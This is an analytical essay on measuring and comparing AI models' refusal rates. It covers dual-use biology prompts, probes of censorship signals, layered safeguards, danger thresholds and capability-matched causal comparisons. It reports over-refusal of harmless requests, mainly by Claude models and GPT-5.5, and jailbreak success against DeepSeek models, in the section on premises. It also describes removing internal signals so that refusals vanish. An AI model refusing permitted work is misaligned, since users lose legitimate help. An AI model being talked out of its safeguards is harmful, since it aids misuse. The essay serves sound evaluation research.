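A model can refuse a request as harmful only if it recognises the harm. Several models in the biology benchmark refused plainly harmful requests but answered most of the dual-use ones, where the danger lies in the protein and the stated purpose is legitimate research. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had the largest gap, refusing 89.3 percent of the plainly harmful prompts and 6.8 percent of the dual-use prompts. Zhipu's GLM-5 refused 73.3 percent and 8.9 percent. This may be because the models recognise harm when the user states a harmful purpose, but not when they have to infer the risk from the name of an organism or toxin.

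The answers suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help on at least a tenth of them. Of their 540 partially helpful answers, the judges marked 175, or about a third, as citing a safety policy, possible misuse or a biological threat. In those cases, the model had evidently detected a risk and still gave some help. The other two thirds are harder to interpret, since a model can detect a risk without mentioning it.

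GPT-5.4 Mini had the opposite pattern, refusing 42.1 percent of dual-use prompts but only 10.7 percent of plainly harmful ones. It would be strange for a model to recognise hidden dangers better than open ones, and the scoring may explain part of the difference. Judges read the answers to the dual-use prompts, and about a third of the refusals they found were deflections, in which the model changed or narrowed the task. A program scored the answers to the plainly harmful prompts by searching the first 600 characters of each for strong refusal phrases. When the team compared the program with the judges on 150 other answers, its only mistakes were four hedged refusals it missed. That error is small, but it could be much larger for a model that often refuses by deflecting.

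Models also make the opposite error, refusing harmless requests because they contain alarming words. Greater capability, alongside changes in training, probably helped newer models to stop refusing XSTest questions such as how to kill a Python process. But any remaining over-refusal is not necessarily a sign of weak capability. In the biology benchmark, no technical keyword appears in only one of the three risk levels, yet Claude models still refused many of the harmless prompts. Their refusal rate depended on the task, at 10.1 percent for harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6 percent for harmless requests to design an enzyme.

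This looks more like a policy about what users could do with the result than a failure to understand the request. The team had ranked the eight types of task in advance by how directly someone could act on the answer, and the refusal rates largely followed that order. They caution that they did not reword the prompts, so they cannot rule out a reaction to words such as "design". GPT-5.5's refusals are harder to explain either way, because it refused 57.9 percent of the harmless prompts but only 51.9 percent of those about dangerous pathogens in the middle risk level.

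### Detecting a subject without refusing it

If models differ in how well they recognise sensitive requests, their internal states should differ too. Frank looked for such differences in nine openly available models, with 3.8 to 9.4 billion parameters, from four Chinese companies and Microsoft. He used probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt. His prompts were 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 similar questions on other subjects.

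The probes separated the two sets perfectly in all nine models, but this result means very little, because probes also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology and reached 100 percent when Frank assigned the labels at random. With 48 prompts and about 4,000 numbers per prompt, a classifier can find a dividing line between almost any two groups.

Frank therefore trained each probe on five of the six sensitive topics and tested it on the sixth. Probes trained on random labels now scored about 50 percent, which is chance level. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 93.8 and 100 percent in the eight models he reports, with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B both at 99.0 percent. These scores come from each model's best layer, which Frank picked after seeing the results. Averaged over a range of layers he had fixed beforehand, Phi-4-mini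 scored 83.3 percent and Zhipu's GLM-4 scored 78.8 percent. Two of the topics also had only one sensitive question each.

The test shows that even small models carry a signal that distinguishes the sensitive questions from the others, whether or not the developer trained them to censor anything. But even a perfect score on a new topic would not prove that a model detects political sensitivity, because all six sensitive topics relate to China or its ruling party, and the comparison questions do not concern the party. A probe might have learned to recognise Chinese subjects in general.

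Their answers differed greatly. Frank gave four of the models 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, once normally and once with a signal unrelated to politics removed from the model. Removing the signal did not change the overall pattern. Human reviewers coded the 32 answers from each model. Reviewers could give an answer more than one label, so the rows can add up to more than 100 percent.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
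|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

Ranking the four models by refusal rate would make GLM-4-9B the most censored, although it was by far the most accurate. It would also put the two models that mostly produced propaganda level with the American one. Phi-4-mini, the smallest model in the study, was often evasive, which may partly reflect its weak Chinese. The two reviewers agreed completely on refusals but only moderately on what counted as evasive.

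Frank describes the difference as "routing", meaning the learned link between detecting a subject and responding in a particular way. To test whether the signal he had found affects behaviour, he removed it from four models while they generated answers, and refusals disappeared. However, across GLM-4, the small DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini combined, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, so the claim that this intervention restores factual answers has little evidence behind it. In Qwen3-8B, the intervention also damaged the model's knowledge. Only 1 percent of its answers were accurate, and some replaced the events at Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor.

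Given these results, poor recognition probably does not explain why models differ in refusing political questions that openly name their subject. Models with 4 billion parameters already distinguish the topics, so frontier models almost certainly can. Poor recognition could still explain differences on disguised requests, which Frank did not test. Recognising that a question is about Tiananmen is much easier than working out that a protein design could make a toxin more dangerous. Differences in capability are therefore more likely to distort comparisons based on specialised or disguised harms than those based on well-known political topics.

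Frank also tested 46 models from 28 developers on 32 prompts about China and 32 parallel prompts about Western events, with the Kent State shootings as the counterpart to Tiananmen, for example. He measured how much more often each model censored the prompts about China. Of the 38 models with usable results, four had gaps above 20 points: Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon Nova at 38 and a model from Meituan at 21. Another 29 were within 10 points of zero, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and models from MiniMax, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The measure probably covers more than outright refusal, since Qwen3-8B refused only 12.5 percent of sensitive English prompts in another of Frank's tests.

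An earlier round of the same screen used only eight prompts of each kind, and its results were misleading. When the number of prompts rose to 32, Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points to 9, a DeepSeek model's fell from 75 to −3, and ERNIE's rose from −50 to 74. With eight prompts, one changed answer shifts the refusal rate by 12.5 points, so a few chance refusals can be mistaken for a national policy.

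## Safeguards that developers attach to their most capable models

A more capable model may also refuse more because its developer has given it stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic test new models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model passes a set threshold, the company adds filters around it or trains it to refuse more requests. The stronger model then refuses more than a weaker one, even though the company applies the same policy to both.

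### Danger thresholds

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which rates models separately on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI). Models get extra safeguards at two levels, High and the more severe Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since. In September, GPT-6 Astra became its first model at the Critical level.

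Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI tested them on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In response, OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky cyber requests. It concedes that the tighter limits obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. The more skilled model could therefore refuse more often on a test of harmless security questions.

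Price does not reliably indicate which models have these safeguards. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, but it succeeded in 50.5 percent of attempts on the Chrome test, well above the previous flagship's rate. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Sol also came within 0.5 percent of Astra on a programming benchmark. A study that separated frontier models from lower-cost ones by price would put a model with Critical-level safeguards in each group.

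A developer may make a model's refusals stricter to make up for a weakness, not only because the model is more capable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it adjusted both new models' refusals of high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules).

Anthropic ties safeguards to capability through its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under it, the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Later that year, it released the small Haiku 4.5 under a lower safety level. This difference could explain why Haiku 4.5 refused far fewer hazardous biology prompts than most larger Claude models in the tests by Marshall and colleagues.

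*RefusalBench* also suggests the policy as a plausible source of Anthropic's high refusal rates, and claims that no other developer in its panel has published a counterpart. But OpenAI's framework is an obvious counterpart, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only American model not made by Anthropic to refuse more than 5 percent of the benchmark's harmless prompts. Having a framework does not by itself lead to high refusal rates, though, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini seldom refused these prompts.

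Because safeguards depend on capability thresholds, refusal rates may rise in steps rather than smoothly with benchmark scores. A model just below a threshold can have few extra safeguards while a slightly stronger one has many. The effect should be largest on the subjects that the thresholds cover. It can seriously distort a comparison based on biology or hacking prompts, but there is little reason to expect it in answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen.

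### Three layers behind one refusal rate

A developer can stop a request at three points. An input classifier, a separate program, checks the prompt and can block it before the model answers. The model can also refuse, as it learned to do in training. An output filter checks the answer and can withhold it or cut it short. OpenAI combines learned refusals with classifiers outside the model. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse, much as Frank's probes read signals about political topics.

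These layers add up to a single refusal rate. Suppose the input classifier blocks a share *a* of the prompts, the model refuses a share *b* of those that reach it, and the output filter stops a share *c* of the remaining answers. The total refusal rate is then:

R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

If an input classifier blocks 20 percent of prompts, the model refuses 10 percent of those it receives, and an output filter blocks 5 percent of the remaining responses, the total is 31.6 percent. A second model with the same output filter but no input classifier reaches the same total if it refuses 28 percent of prompts itself, nearly three times the first model's share. A public test cannot correct for this difference because testers cannot see how the first model would have responded to the prompts its classifier blocked.

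Developers rely on the layers to different degrees. LatchBio, a company that runs its own biosecurity benchmark, reports that Grok 4.6's refusals of biology requests come mainly from the model itself, while those of the other models it tested come overwhelmingly from moderation outside the model. Outside testers can only partly check such claims. LatchBio acknowledges in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that on closed services it could not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other system-level safeguards.

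Safeguards can also vary by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A researcher who sends hundreds of prompts about pathogens or hacking from one account might be flagged too. Their study would then measure a stricter version of the model than most customers get.

### One model under different safeguards

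Testers can measure the layers separately if the developer lets them switch some off. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind BioTIER, had this kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions that share one checkpoint (a saved state of the trained model) but have different safeguards. In one test, the model should refuse requests for help getting past the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders.

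| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | 100% |
| First version without classifiers | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version without classifiers | Off | 100% |
| "Railfree" version | Off | 0% |

A railfree model has neither system-level filters nor learned refusals, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8 percent on these tasks, so lack of skill does not explain the other versions' refusals.

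OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the 2.1 percent refusal rate. Anyone testing with production safeguards would have seen a refusal rate of 100 percent both before and after the update, and missed a change of almost 98 points in the model's own refusals. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off. Newer models evidently do not always refuse more than older ones, and their classifiers can hide the difference.

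Capability hardly varied between versions. The four versions that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59 and 62 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. These scores leave out refused questions, so the versions may not have answered the same set, but a three-point gap could not plausibly explain refusal rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

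The 2.1 percent also depends on the scoring rule. In some cases the first version replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio did not count this as a refusal, and it warns that the help might still transfer to dangerous sequences. *RefusalBench* would probably have called such an answer a deflection and counted it as a refusal.

Safeguards can also change after release. While SecureBio was finishing its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Google added refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. The paper reports that this raised the model's refusals of hazardous prompts by almost 30 percent without affecting its answers to permitted ones. The change took place within about three months, under the same model name. Two studies of "Gemini 3.1 Pro" from different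 months may therefore report different refusal rates and both be correct, so studies should give the test date as well as the model name.

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are reportedly another case of one model under different safeguards. If so, any difference in how often they refuse comes from the safeguards, not from the model's capability. A comparison that listed them as two frontier models would count the same model twice, and one that included just one of them would miss the other's refusal rate. Their benchmark scores could still differ if a test marked refused questions as wrong.

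### Where Anthropic's refusals arise

The *RefusalBench* team had no access to versions with the filters switched off, so it had to infer the source of refusals from the public services. It attributes Anthropic's refusals to the whole access path, partly because 2,218 of the Claude models' 2,223 refusals (99.8 percent) carry the same reason code, the one for safety policy. The team takes this as a sign that a few stock refusals cover many different prompts, with little case-by-case reasoning by the model.

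The code is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. When a service returned a notice that it had filtered the content, the team's rule was to record a refusal for safety policy without asking the judges. If most of the Claude refusals were such notices, the near-perfect agreement follows from that rule. Safety policy was also the most common reason for refusals by the other developers' models.

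The notices are better evidence of a filter. The four Claude models refused all 300 attempts in the positive control, and every refusal came back as filtered content. Filter notices also made up the vast majority of Claude refusals in the later test of alternative system prompts. However, the paper attributes the notices to Amazon's Bedrock service in one passage, to OpenRouter (a service that passes requests on to many models) in another, and to Anthropic's own API in a third.

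The refusal rates also suggest a shared filter. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.9, 33.3 and 32.3 percent of the harmless prompts, and all three refused between 91.5 and 91.9 percent of the prompts at the middle risk level. Without a shared filter, three models would be unlikely to have such similar rates, although similar training could have the same effect. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless prompts, so the model or its filters had changed.

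The team tested four alternative system prompts to check whether the original instructions had produced these results. If a filter decides before the model does, changing the model's instructions should make little difference. Across the four alternatives, the overall refusal rate varied by 5.6 points for Opus 4.7 and 6.7 for Sonnet 4.6, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the three models from other developers. The team concluded that the stability of the Claude models' refusal rates supports its explanation.

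Of the 36 prompts, 24 concerned dangerous organisms or toxins, and both Claude models refused all of these under every system prompt. This result is informative about the instructions that encouraged the model to help, because the refusal rate could have fallen but didn't. It can't be used to assess the instruction to refuse more, because the rate was already 100%. All of the variation came from the 12 harmless prompts, so it was three times as large among them as in the overall figures.

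| System prompt | Opus 4.7, harmless prompts refused | Sonnet 4.6, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original: helpful research assistant | 91.7% | 41.7% |
| None | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| Senior researcher who uses judgement about risks | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| User is a credentialed researcher doing approved work | 100% | 61.7% |
| Decline anything that might help cause harm | 100% | 41.7% |

Sonnet refused most often when the system prompt vouched for the user, the opposite of what one would expect. A filter applied only to the user's request would not be affected by the system prompt, so either the filter also covers the system prompt or some of the refusals come from the model itself. The difference could also be partly chance, because each figure comes from only 60 answers to 12 prompts, and the confidence intervals for 41.7 and 61.7 percent overlap.

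The paper claims that no overall rate fell outside the 95 percent confidence interval for the original system prompt, but three of the eight Claude rates in its table did. Opus reached 100 percent under two of the alternative prompts, above its upper limit of 98.8, and Sonnet reached 87.2 percent under one, above its limit of 85.7. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that a filter produced many of the Claude models' refusals. It cannot show how often the models would refuse without a filter, or whether the filter acted on the prompt or on the answer.

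### Filters in a comparison of open and closed models

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index that accounts for some of these differences. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five sets of tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests answered and, unlike Youden's J, gives more weight to the harmful requests. The article also distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which a single rate would merge.

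The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, where any filters are active. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. Artificial Analysis does this to simulate a motivated wrongdoer, who could download an open model and run it without filters but could not do the same with a closed one. The unequal treatment is therefore realistic for judging the risk of misuse.

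Comparing countries on this index would be a problem because several of the best-known Chinese models have open weights, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. If the open models were tested locally, any gap between the two groups would include the effect of filters on the closed models only. The effect of such filters could be large, since Kimi K3 refused far more benign prompts through Moonshot's own service than on another company's servers. If Moonshot's filters caused most of that difference, a local test would miss most of the refusals that the company's own customers encounter.

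The same difference affects Artificial Analysis's chart of refusal against its measure of intelligence. If the most capable models are mostly closed, they will also be the ones tested with filters. Refusal could then appear to rise with capability even if the models' own refusals did not. Plotting open and closed models separately would remove much of this problem, though developers of closed models would still differ in how heavily they filter.

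## Three questions a comparison can ask, and when capability should be held fixed

If a company's best model refuses more because it passed a danger threshold, a researcher could treat the extra refusals as a distortion to remove or as part of the result. The right choice depends on what the comparison is meant to find out:

- How often will this product refuse its users?
- Would two developers' models refuse differently if they were equally capable?
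- How does refusal change as one developer's models become more capable?

The same refusal rates can go into all three, so it is easy to collect data for one and draw a conclusion about another.

### What users of a product will experience

A buyer needs the refusal rate of the actual product, with whatever capability and filters it has. *RefusalBench* gives the example of automated protein design, where a language model runs a chain of software tools and a single refusal stops the whole job. If each of five steps had an independent 10 percent chance of refusal, the job would fail 41 percent of the time.

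Adjusting for capability would make this kind of comparison worse. Conroy and Murray (2020), in *Let the question determine the methods*, argue that adjusting for confounders is often unnecessary and can do harm when epidemiologists only want to describe something. One reason, given in a review that discourages "ritualistic adjustment" (*The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*), is that the adjusted figures describe a population that does not exist. Similarly, a refusal rate adjusted to equal capability may not describe any product on sale.

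Descriptive studies may still need weights. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* explains that researchers may have to account for a variable if their sample differs from the population they want to describe. If 90 percent of a developer's traffic goes to its cheapest model, an average that counts all its models equally will not show what its typical user experiences. Models should then be weighted by their share of usage within each developer.

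### A diagram of the causes

Asking whether two developers would differ at equal capability is a causal question, and a diagram helps to answer it. Each arrow in the diagram means that one factor affects another:

- Developer → safeguards, because each company decides what its models should refuse.
- Developer → capability, because companies differ in money, data and engineering.
- Capability → safeguards, because some companies add protections when a model passes a danger threshold.
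- Capability → refusal, because a weak model may miss a disguised harm or admit that it cannot do a task.
- Safeguards → refusal.

The diagram should also include the researcher's choice of models. This choice determines which capability levels represent each developer, although it doesn't affect how any model behaves.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses diagrams like this to decide which variables to adjust for. Its simplest example of a good control is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. A researcher who picks mostly flagships from developer A and mostly small models from developer B creates the same kind of imbalance, even though being capable does not make a model come from A. Capability then confounds the comparison, and adjusting for it removes the imbalance.

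### Calculating the gap at equal capability

The standard adjustment comes from epidemiology. *Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates it with an invented study of 20 heart patients. Seven of the 13 who receive a transplant die (54 percent), as do three of the seven who don't (43 percent), so transplants look harmful. But 69 percent of the transplant patients were in critical condition, compared with 43 percent of the others. With or without a transplant, two thirds of the critical patients die, as do a quarter of the rest. Applying these rates to the same mix of patients gives a death rate of 50 percent for both treatments, so transplants looked harmful only because critical patients were more likely to receive them.

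This method is called standardisation. For refusals, capability takes the place of the patient's condition:

standardised gap = Σ w(c) × [r_A(c) − r_B(c)]

Here c is a level of capability, r_A(c) and r_B(c) are the two developers' refusal rates at that level, and w(c) is the weight given to that level. The weights add up to 1, and Σ means summing over all levels.

Suppose a study includes four flagships and one small model from developer A, and one flagship and four small models from developer B. Both developers' flagships refuse 60 percent of the prompts, and their small models refuse 10 percent. The raw average is 50 percent for A and 20 percent for B, a gap of 30 points, even though the developers don't differ at either level. The standardised gap is therefore zero under any weights.

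Now suppose B really is more permissive, with refusal rates of 40 percent for its flagship and 5 percent for its small models. Its raw average falls to 12 percent, and the raw gap grows to 38 points. At equal capability, the gap is 20 points for flagships and 5 points for small models. The standardised gap depends on how much each level counts:

| Weights | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|
| None (raw averages) | 38 points |
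| A's mix: 80% flagship, 20% small | 17 points |
| Equal: 50% flagship, 50% small | 12.5 points |
| B's mix: 20% flagship, 80% small | 8 points |

With equal weights, about two thirds of the raw gap comes from the choice of models. Each of the three standardised figures describes a different mix of products, so none is the single correct one. Which developer looks stricter can also depend on the weights. If A's flagships refused 20 points more than B's but its small models refused 10 points less, A would look stricter by 5 points under equal weights, and B would look stricter by 4 points under B's mix. A study should therefore publish the gap at each level as well as the average.

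Two levels are also a crude measure of capability. If A's flagships are much stronger than B's, standardisation does not remove that difference.

### When capability is part of the policy difference

Suppose that, in the earlier case where both developers refuse 60 and 10 percent, the ten models are all that the two companies sell. B deliberately keeps four of its models too weak to pass a danger threshold, for example by leaving research on pathogens out of their training data. The 30-point gap is then a real result of B's decisions. Capability is a mediator because B's policy affects refusal through capability.

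Standardising still gives a difference of zero, and the models still refuse equally at equal capability. But it would be wrong to report that the two companies have the same safety policy, because the adjustment has removed the effect of B's decision about training data. Cinelli and colleagues explain that controlling for a mediator blocks the effect the analyst wants to estimate. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) allows the adjustment for estimating the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the mediator, but not for estimating the total effect.

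Data alone do not show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. In a health survey example from Ho's *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (2025), people who exercised enough had a blood-sugar marker 1.7 units lower than people who didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and education. Adjusting for obesity as well reduced the difference to 1.5. That is the better estimate if obesity makes people exercise less, but it leaves out part of the benefit if exercise prevents obesity. Ho suggests using subject knowledge to choose a main analysis and reporting the alternatives beside it. In the example with the more permissive developer B, A refuses more on both measures, but the raw gap is 38 points and the standardised gap is 12.5.

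The way researchers measure capability can cause a similar problem. Suppose a model could solve 80 percent of a benchmark's questions but refuses one in ten of them, whatever their difficulty. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 72 percent, and a researcher would match it with a weaker model that solves 72 percent and refuses none. The benchmark score partly reflects the refusals the researcher is trying to explain. Scoring only the questions a model attempts would reduce this error, although a model that refuses the hardest questions would then seem more capable than it is.

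Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce error. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that if some other factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, the adjustment can make a direct effect appear where none exists. Release date could be such a factor, because newer models tend to be more capable and developers keep changing how their models refuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). Matching the two on capability would therefore compare a new Chinese model with an older American one, and a change in refusal practices over those months could look like a difference between the companies.

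### When capability is the cause under study

A researcher who wants to know how greater capability affects refusal has to let capability vary and should keep the developer the same. Safeguards are now the mediator, since a stronger model may receive extra filters. A study of what customers gain or lose by choosing the stronger model should leave those filters on. To find out whether the stronger model itself refuses more, researchers would need to hold the filters fixed or switch them off.

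*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, changes behaviour such as giving false information or agreeing with a misleading user. Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a less capable model may make more of these errors even if its disposition has not changed. The paper calls this a "capability confound", though in the diagram above capability would be a mediator, because fine-tuning changes it. Across four behaviours, the correlations between the change in capability and the change in behaviour ran from −0.04 to −0.27. Larger losses of capability tended to accompany larger shifts in behaviour, as expected if lost capability contributed to the errors, but correlations this weak suggest that it explains little of the change.

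### When one group has no models at the other's level

Standardisation needs a refusal rate from both developers at every level of capability. If B has no flagship, r_B(c) is undefined for flagships, so the sum is missing a term. *Causal Inference* calls this requirement positivity. In a medical study, it means that patients in every condition must have some chance of receiving each treatment.

*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, distinguishes gaps in the data that arise by chance from gaps that are bound to occur. If the study left out a flagship that B sells, the researcher can add it, but more testing won't help if B has never built one.

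CAISI combined 16 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. Researchers could compare refusals at roughly equal capability using V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, but CAISI had tested no Chinese model that would allow the same comparison with GPT-5.5.

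Whether two groups of models overlap in capability also depends on the choice of benchmarks and on the subject. NIST reports that DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On one science benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74 percent, between Opus 4.6 at 72 and GPT-5.5 at 79, but on a set of hacking challenges it scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. The same models might therefore be comparable on chemistry prompts but not on hacking prompts.

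Statistical software will often produce an answer despite this gap in the data, by assuming that a trend among weaker models continues among stronger ones. Suppose A's flagships refuse 60 percent and its small models 10 percent, while B has only small models, which refuse 5 percent. A flagship from B could refuse anything from 0 to 100 percent. With equal weights, the standardised difference (A minus B) could therefore be between −17.5 and 32.5 points, and any narrower range depends on an assumption. Assuming a smooth trend is especially risky here, because threshold safeguards can make refusal rates jump.

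It is safer to compare only the levels that both developers cover, which gives a gap of 5 points for small models. But as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out, restricting a sample in this way changes the quantity being estimated. We can't infer from the 5-point gap how B would treat a flagship.

### Can capability vary apart from the developer?

A critic might object that "equal capability" is artificial. To build a model as strong as GPT-5.5, DeepSeek would need different chips, data and perhaps staff, and the result might no longer resemble DeepSeek in other ways. Health researchers similarly dispute whether race can count as a cause. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* reports that many authors reject race as a well-defined intervention because no experimenter can assign it. Some studies avoid the problem by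 testing something narrower that an experimenter can change, such as the race stated on a job application.

Narrower tests are possible with language models too. Testers can change a model's filters, system prompt or host, although they can't assign it to a different developer. SecureBio, for example, compared versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. Developers also vary capability by selling models of several sizes. Where both companies sell a model at the same capability level, the standardised gap compares existing products rather than imaginary ones. The objection is correct for levels at which one company has no product.

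Even at equal capability, a gap in refusal is not purely a difference in policy, because the developers may still differ in their customers, the laws they work under and the way they serve their models. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a direct comparison of models must also fix, match or adjust for factors such as prompting, memory, tools and generation settings, and that the result then holds only for that setup.

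### From "refuses less" to "cares less"

These distinctions matter most when someone infers motives from a difference in refusal rates. The argument "country X's models refuse less, so its developers care less about safety" depends on at least six premises, and capability or the choice of models can undermine most of them.

| Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|
| The tested models represent what X's developers offer | The panel has mostly small models from X and mostly flagships from elsewhere |
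| The study counts only refusals on principle | Models from elsewhere admit that they cannot do a task or return empty answers, while X's models guess |
| A careful model should refuse these prompts | The prompts are harmless, and models from elsewhere react to alarming words |
| X's models recognise the harm and help anyway | Weaker models miss a disguised harm |
| Equally careful developers would have equal refusal rates | Only models that pass a danger threshold receive extra safeguards |
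| Concern about safety takes the form of refusals | X's developers remove dangerous training data or delay a release instead |

Even if the argument that X's developers are careless rests on a false premise, they may still be careless. Some of these explanations also only partly excuse a developer. For example, a company whose model misses disguised harms could have put a filter in front of it.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a reaction that treats the evaluation as proof that Chinese models in general are easier to subvert.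 The evaluation cannot prove this because all the Chinese models it tested came from one developer.

The premise about prompts is sound, since any careful model should refuse an overtly malicious request. Capability is unlikely to explain most of the gap. One of the four American models, GPT-5 mini, matched the results of DeepSeek's best model at a lower cost, according to Axios. If the 8 percent is a plain average of all four American models, none of them can have responded to more than 32 percent of the requests, which is 62 points below the rate for DeepSeek's most secure model. The result is strong evidence that DeepSeek's models had weaker protection against this technique, but it does not show whether the company lacked concern, money or time.

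## Building a panel of models matched on capability

Comparing two countries' models at equal capability requires models that really are about equally capable. A capability-matched panel provides them by pairing each model from one group with a model of similar measured capability from the other. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a measure of capability before looking at any refusals.
2. Set the largest difference in capability allowed within a pair, and leave out models that have no partner within that limit.
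3. Check that both groups cover the same range of capability.
4. Test both models in a pair at about the same date, through the same kind of access path and with the same system prompt and reasoning setting.
5. Compare refusal rates pair by pair, on the same prompts.
6. Repeat the matching with a second measure of capability.

Researchers should make the first two choices before seeing any refusal data, because different measures produce different pairs. A researcher who has already seen the refusal rates might, without meaning to, pick the measure whose pairs show the gap they expected.

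### Choosing a measure

General indices are convenient because they already cover many models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so it can rank two models that were tested on different benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to measure how far the models in academic studies lag behind the frontier. GPT-5 anchors the scale at 150. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5, which is a major version newer and a tier higher, scores 149.9. A limit of eight points would therefore let the models in a pair differ by about a generation, so a limit of two or three points would be more sensible.

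The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a set of benchmarks that the company runs itself, which keeps test conditions similar across models. Gringras and Salahshoor check their main results using this index and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. A matched study can also use a second index to check its main results.

A general index can hide differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in hacking. It is therefore better to pair models using a test in the same subject as the prompts, but such tests usually cover fewer models, and their averages can also mislead. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight models on 203 tasks using real life-science data. The tasks had three levels: checking data for faults, analysing it, and proposing hypotheses. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's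 GPT-5.6 Sol at checking data, by 83.5 points to 80.1, but scored only 3.5 out of 100 for analysis in one of the eight fields, experiments that switch genes off with CRISPR.

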